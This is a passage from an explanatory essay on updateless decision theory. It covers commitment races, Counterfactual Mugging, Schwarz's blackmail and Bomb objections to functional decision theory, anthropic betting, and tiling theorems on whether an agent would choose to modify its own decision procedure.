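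He also doubts that competition would favour one approach. An agent that commits aggressively does very well when others give way and very badly when they don't. At *y* = 0.8, Cara gains 0.4 on average from committing, but she has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten such games without a crash. More cautious agents that update may survive longer, but agents that exploit them may take much of what they have.

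Kokotajlo expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races better than people do. He is more worried about agents that follow expected consequences too narrowly, or that commit while they are still immature. He once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

There may be no single best policy for the agents to converge on. A sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock in the road, so the rock gets the payoff of 3. Two identical sensible drivers can't both get 3, so the rock does better against a sensible driver than the driver does against a copy of itself. One participant in the discussion of *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* concluded that the best player of a game depends on which other players exist. Dai thinks the solution may be a mixture of trading and racing, in which everyone tries to make the best commitments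 they can as quickly as they can.

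## Is it rational to follow the policy, or only to have committed to it?

Kokotajlo's relief at never having bound himself raises the question of what an unbound agent should do. Causal, evidential and updateless agents agree that, before the toss, an agent should bind itself to pay Omega. They disagree about whether an agent that is still free to refuse should pay once it knows the coin landed tails.

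Philosophers have long asked the same question about plans. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even after another option looks better. A resolute agent that had planned to pay Omega would pay without a contract. But the agent in Nesov's problem never had the chance to make a plan. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory covers that agent too, because it requires agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do, given their initial beliefs. Dai, Soares and Fallenstein take much the same position, holding that a policy's value in advance determines what to do now.

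### Rational to become, irrational to do

Schwarz accepts that one can gain by being the kind of agent that sticks to such policies, but denies that this makes it rational to follow them later. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His main objection applies equally to UDT.

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. He is extremely good at predicting people and threatens only those he expects to pay. You will never be in a similar position again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because you have already received the threat and can no longer avoid it.

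The example needs a very good predictor. Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer predicts wrongly, and *R* the cost of ruin in dollars:

Expected loss from a policy of paying = (1 − *e*) × 1

Expected loss from a policy of refusing = *e* × *R*

If ruin costs $100,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 cases. If he is wrong once in 1,000, refusing costs $100 on average and paying costs about $1, so an updateless agent pays the dollar, as Schwarz would.

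In 2019 the philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar objection with a harsher case called Bomb. In a slightly altered version, you must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box leaves you with a few hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is either empty or holds a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there only if she expected you to take the right-hand box on seeing the bomb. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and you can see the bomb.

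Someone whose policy is to take the left-hand box anyway will almost always find it empty and have nothing to clean. Judged by the prior, this policy is better unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. People accept far larger risks of a terrible death to save an afternoon, for example when they drive. So an updateless agent with most people's values takes the left-hand box even when the bomb is in it.

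A defender can say that the case describes only the one agent in a trillion trillion for whom a good policy turned out badly, and that every policy involving risk has its unlucky cases. But the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box, just as a driver who sees a lorry coming towards her can still brake. Nobody thinks that the driver's decision to set out obliges her not to brake.

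Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He thinks that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over whole lifetimes because they receive fewer threats.

He also has a case in which FDT agents seem to live worse lives. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. Suppose a miserable life is worth 10 to you, a childless one 30, and never existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that your father followed the same theory as you. If the theory recommends having children, you get 10, and if it doesn't,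 you expect 30(1 − *q*). FDT therefore recommends having children if *q* is above two thirds, while a causal agent stays childless and gets 30. An updateless agent would make the same choice as an FDT agent if its prior left open whether it exists, like Demski's agent that plants flowers in order to be created. A defender can answer that more such agents exist, but this again compares them from a standpoint that no living person occupies.

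Schwarz also complains that standard theories rest on general arguments as well as on cases. Representation theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and he asks which of these conditions FDT rejects. A reader of Demski's essay *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought that Savage's version supports choosing policies. An "act" in Savage's theorem can be anything that assigns an outcome to each state the agent doesn't control, and a policy does this. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. An agent that has seen tails can rank whole policies by its new probabilities and still satisfy Savage's conditions. It will then prefer refusing to paying.

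### Committing without calling it rational

Someone can agree with Schwarz about what is rational and still behave like an updateless agent by committing, as early as she can, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Ordinary expected utility reasoning supports making this commitment now, since predictors she meets later will treat her better. When Omega asks for $100, she pays because of something like loyalty to her past self. She doesn't need to claim that she can control the past or that the heads branch is real. On this view, research on UDT is an attempt to work out exactly what such a commitment covers.

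This makes the behaviour easier to understand, as it resembles getting up early because you resolved to the night before. But unlike the $1,000 contract, a private resolution carries no penalty for breaking it. If the agent can still refuse, she can ask on tails why she should keep the resolution, which returns us to the question about resolute choice. If the resolution makes refusing psychologically impossible, she has no decision left to make, and Schwarz could accept everything that happens.

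Loyalty to a past commitment also requires that an earlier self made one. A general commitment made years ago covers Omega's offer even if she had never heard of Omega. But if she first considers the matter after learning that the coin landed tails, no earlier self adopted the plan. She can then be loyal only to what an earlier self would have decided, which is Meacham's position.

### Who receives the gain?

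Demski's essay divides the problems in which updateless reasoning helps into two classes. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that one-boxes despite having calculated what is in the box leaves with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Demski calls this case "all-upside" because the deciding agent collects the money. Counterfactual Mugging is "mixed-upside". The agent that decides after seeing tails loses $100 and gains nothing, while the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes is real. How large that gain looks depends entirely on the prior.

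One reader objected that other possible selves receive the gain in both problems. In Counterfactual Mugging, the agent that sees tails exists whether or not it pays. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that chooses differently can prevent its own situation from ever arising. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment replaces some possible worlds with definitely better ones, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

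Bomb shows that a tiny change can move a problem from one class to the other. If the predictor never made mistakes, someone willing to take the left-hand box would never see a bomb there, and the policy would harm no one. An error rate of one in a trillion trillion creates a single situation in which the policy kills the person who follows it, and MacAskill puts the reader in that situation.

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. This works for problems with only upside, because one can point to the money. Neither that argument nor the symmetric version of Omega's offer carries over to Counterfactual Mugging, where someone who pays on tails just ends up $100 poorer.

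An agent could therefore accept updateless reasoning only in all-upside problems. Demski mentions an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that did this. He thinks the two kinds of problem may need separate mechanisms, with firm guarantees for all-upside problems and something weaker and messier for the rest.

Another reader thought this a waste of time because such an agent wouldn't last. If someone offers today to make it an agent that pays Omega tomorrow, it should accept by ordinary expected utility reasoning. Only a fully updateless agent has what the reader called reflective consistency, meaning it doesn't want to replace its way of deciding. Demski answered that full updatelessness may be impossible for mathematical coins. He considered giving up reflective consistency or finding another way to get whatever made it attractive.

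The reader's argument extends to mixed-upside problems, but only for agents that can rewrite themselves before the coin lands. An agent that first hears of the offer after the coin has landed gains nothing by becoming the kind of agent that pays.

### Four reasons to pay anyway

Someone who wasn't already updateless would need a reason, based on her current beliefs and desires, to do something that looks worse according to them. The four main candidate reasons don't all justify paying in the same situations.

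The agent may have made a general commitment earlier. Its scope depends on the decision theory she held at the time, since a causal agent would exclude cases in which the prediction had already been made. Neither a causal nor an evidential agent would commit to paying for the sake of possibilities she had already ruled out.

She may care about what happens in the branch where the coin landed heads. Suppose she thinks that branch exists and matters as much as her own, but values a dollar there at *w* times a dollar here. Paying is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.01, because 10,000*w* is then more than 100. Paying for this reason is ordinary generosity and needs no new decision theory. Nesov made the coin deterministic to rule out this motive. She could still value what would have happened in a world that doesn't exist, though it is harder to explain why anyone should.

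She may suspect that she is a copy Omega is running to make its prediction, which would give even a causal agent a reason to pay.

Finally, she may have rejected every alternative. Perhaps she gives up causal decision theory because it recommends two-boxing, and evidential decision theory because it recommends paying in XOR blackmail. She may also distrust any theory whose recommendations depend on a disputed rule for self-locating credences, since some combinations of theory and rule lead to sure losses. That leaves UDT, but elimination gives her no basis for choosing a prior. She also can't count refusing to pay Omega as a failure of the other theories without assuming that keeping the $100 is a way of losing, which the refuser denies.

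| Reason for paying | Does an agent with no warning pay on tails? | Does it pay if the coin is a digit it has always known? |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier general commitment | Yes, if it committed before learning the result | No |
| Concern for the heads branch | Yes, if it cares enough | Only if it cares about impossible worlds |
| It may be inside the prediction | Only if Omega runs suitable copies | Only if Omega also alters what the copies know |
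| Every other theory fails | Yes, under a prior that gives heads some weight | Only under a prior that leaves the digit open |

Most of these reasons therefore stop well short of the position that Dai's agent occupies from the beginning.

### Commit if you can, update if you can't

The 2024 essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the fullest case for an agent that values commitment but still updates. An agent updates anthropically when it changes its beliefs on learning that it is making a particular observation, as Sleeping Beauty does if she becomes more confident of tails on waking. An evidential agent that does this can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, so many people conclude that it shouldn't update.

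The essay discusses bets devised by Briggs. With round figures, Beauty can accept a bet on Sunday that wins $15.60 on heads and loses $14.70 on tails. On each awakening she can accept one that loses $19.70 on heads and wins $5.30 on tails. Sunday's bet has an expected value of 45 cents. On waking, a thirder gives tails a probability of ⅔, and as an evidential agent she counts the winnings from both awakenings:

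⅔ × 2 × $5.30 − ⅓ × $19.70 = $0.50

She accepts both kinds of bet. On heads she ends up with $15.60 − $19.70, and on tails with −$14.70 + $10.60. Either way she loses $4.10.

The essay's author denies that this shows a mistake. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she can see that the combination of bets loses, and she will commit to taking only the first. If she can't commit, then on waking she thinks tails is likely enough to make the second bet a good one, and she can no longer undo the first. In both situations she takes her best option. The author treats Counterfactual Mugging the same way, holding that an agent should commit to paying if it has the chance, but refuse if it already faces the request.

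One objection is that an agent that binds itself to ignore its later beliefs doesn't really use them. The author answers that expected utility ranks only the available options. Once Beauty has committed, she can't take the second bet, so not taking it doesn't show that she rejects her own probabilities. The author also finds it odd to choose a rule for forming beliefs because it suits a particular decision theory. Someone unsure between causal and evidential decision theory would then have to adjust her confidence about a coin to match her confidence in each theory.

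The author has less to say to someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be the best ones according to the prior. The author says the world where the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist", and sees no motive for deciding as if it might. But the author can't show that someone who accepts the principle is wrong, and points out that the sure-loss argument gives them no further reason to accept it.

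A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* raised a difficulty about when to commit. Suppose you are undecided about updatelessness, so you resolve that if you ever come to accept it, you will adopt it with respect to the beliefs you hold today. When that day comes, you may reflect that at fifteen you would have made the same resolution about the beliefs you held then, if you had known of the idea. Your failure to do so looks like an accident that you can now correct, but the same reasoning then applies to yourself at ten. You can stop at a commitment you actually made by saying that only real commitments count. But then whether you pay Omega depends on a historical accident, which defenders of UDT want to avoid.

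### Would an updateless agent keep its own theory?

An agent that updates has a reason to rewrite itself before it meets Omega. Defenders of UDT have long expected an updateless agent to have no such reason, and *Understanding Trust* contains the first theorems on the question. Demski and colleagues say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They treat each decision as made by a separate agent-moment. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it could modify the later one but doesn't prefer to.

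In Demski and colleagues' model, a modification rewrites an entry in the agent's policy, fixing what the agent will do on a certain observation. Every modifying action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. If we replace each modifying action with its imitation and write the original action's results directly into the policy, we get what they call the effective policy.

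Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, in which the agent picks a whole policy at once. They assume Policy Fairness, which means that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, so the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it comes to do it. For any policy that includes self-modification, an equally good one then exists without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Omega's offer is fair in this sense, since the prize depends only on whether the agent would pay, but an updating agent would still modify itself before the toss.

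Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every action, leaving no later decision for the earlier self to trust. A realistic agent has to think afresh as situations arise, and they want its earlier self to trust that thinking without predicting the result.

UDT 1.0 fits this better, because its agent chooses one action at a time. But those actions may be badly coordinated, as in Dai's problem of the two numbered copies, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself as one that chooses whole policies.

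The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. A UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if Policy Fairness holds and every policy at least as good overall as the agent's own also looks at least as good action by action. Demski and colleagues criticise this too, because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

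In the third theorem, the agent has to reason about its own procedure. It requires five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification:* each modifying action changes a single entry in the policy, and can't force further modifications.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* forcing a later action is worth the same as performing the imitation and learning that one would take that later action anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* when the agent considers two decisions together, it expects "whatever turns out best" at the later one to be worth at least as much as the best pair of actions it could name.
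- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the later action that looks best alone also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which action this will produce.

Suppose the agent could force its later self to take a certain action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, forcing the action is worth the same as learning that the later self would take it anyway. Neither is worth more than the best pair of actions, and by Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than leaving the later choice to "whatever turns out best". By Action Coordination, "whatever turns out best" is the action the later self would pick by considering its own decision alone. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the later self will pick that action without being forced, so forcing the choice gains nothing.

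Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. It resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to underestimate that value by up to some amount *ε*. The same steps then show that no modification looks better by more than *ε*. The manuscript also argues that, under further assumptions, the average error can shrink to zero as the agent learns.

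An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change may still be indifferent, and the theorems don't rule out an indifferent agent changing anyway. The agent also has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues hope to handle this with a version of logical induction, but have not yet found one that supports a good form of UDT.

### A successor with different correlations

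In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden describes a case where an agent would rather not have an updateless successor. Alice and Bob each build an agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which each agent can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build an agent that always defects, or an updateless evidential agent that chooses by her prior, and Bob has the corresponding options. The two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a ½ chance that Bob will build his, and she doesn't regard her own choice as evidence about what he or his agent will do. Nobody can see which agent the other side has built.

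An updateless successor would cooperate, because by its reckoning cooperating is worth −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4 and defecting is worth nothing. If Bob's updateless agent reasons the same way, Alice's options look like this:

| Alice builds | Her successor pays | She expects from Bob's side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updateless agent | $1 | $5 | $4 |
| An agent that always defects | $0 | $5 | $5 |

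Alice builds the defector. If Bob does the same, they both get nothing, whereas two updateless successors would have earned $9 each. Finnveden expects that, in general, an evidential agent would want its successor to help those whose choices correlated with the agent's own when it built the successor, not those whose choices correlate with the successor's.

Alice uses ordinary evidential reasoning in this example, so it doesn't directly show that an updateless agent would abandon UDT. A participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought the argument extends to updateless agents. An updateless agent's decision about whether to modify itself is different from the decision its later self will make, and the two may correlate with different things. If they do, the earlier self has a reason not to let the later self act on correlations that the earlier decision doesn't share.

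Demski replied that a tiling theorem always depends on assumptions, so one should ask under what conditions a theory tiles. Excluding the counterexample requires assuming that forcing an action has the same correlations as later choosing it, as Fine-Grained Fairness does. If Alice forces her successor to defect, she still expects $5 from Bob's side. But if she learned that an updateless successor would defect of its own accord, she would infer that Bob's would too, and expect nothing. Fine-Grained Fairness requires these two values to be equal.

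Demski considers the assumption natural. He thinks an early modification and a later decision differ only in how the agent arrives at its policy, and in a fair world, that shouldn't affect the outcome. The other participant agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample but doubted that it usually holds in practice. A person who programs a machine probably reasons much as other people do, while the machine, deciding for itself a thousand years later, might have far more in common with other advanced machines.

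### What to build, and what agents would become

An engineer who wants to build a successful agent has to know whom it will meet. Schwarz imagines someone who offers FDT agents only bad options and causal agents excellent ones. The engineer should then build a causal agent, whatever the merits of FDT. In a world like ours, Schwarz would also build a causal agent, but one that cares about others and has some pride. If a blackmail victim would rather be ruined than give in, refusing is the best act given what he cares about, and blackmailers who foresee this leave him alone. Such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that almost never arise.

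His solution changes what the agent wants, so how well it works depends partly on whether the agent's feelings suit the threats it will face. An agent proud enough to accept ruin over $1 may also fight when giving way would be better for everyone. An updateless agent can keep its original desires and calculate which threats to resist, if its prior is good enough.

Outside pressure can make almost any self-modification worthwhile, so an agent's choice to change itself doesn't settle whether its original decision theory was flawed. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski notes that if Omega threatened everything you value unless you became a certain kind of agent, you would become one. He doesn't count this against the theory you started with. He suggests calling an agent inconsistent only if it regrets decisions that follow from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during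 normal operation. An updating agent is inconsistent by this standard in Counterfactual Mugging, where an ordinary coin toss leads it to a decision it would earlier have paid to prevent.

Demski and colleagues treat passing such a test as a strict condition on rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in some sense inconsistent. A causal theorist can reject this condition. If someone offers you $1 million to start believing that seven is even, accepting may be rational, but seven is still odd. She can argue that, in the same way, it may be rational to turn yourself into an agent that pays Omega, even though paying on tails is a mistake.

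The analogy isn't perfect, because seven is odd whatever anyone believes, whereas the two sides have no independent way to check which act is rational. But it explains why the tiling theorems don't settle the dispute over an agent that had no warning. That agent didn't choose its own design, and rewriting itself to pay after seeing tails would only cost it $100. Unless it cares about the heads branch or suspects that Omega is simulating it to make the prediction, it has a reason to pay only if it should still act on its prior after learning that the coin landed tails.
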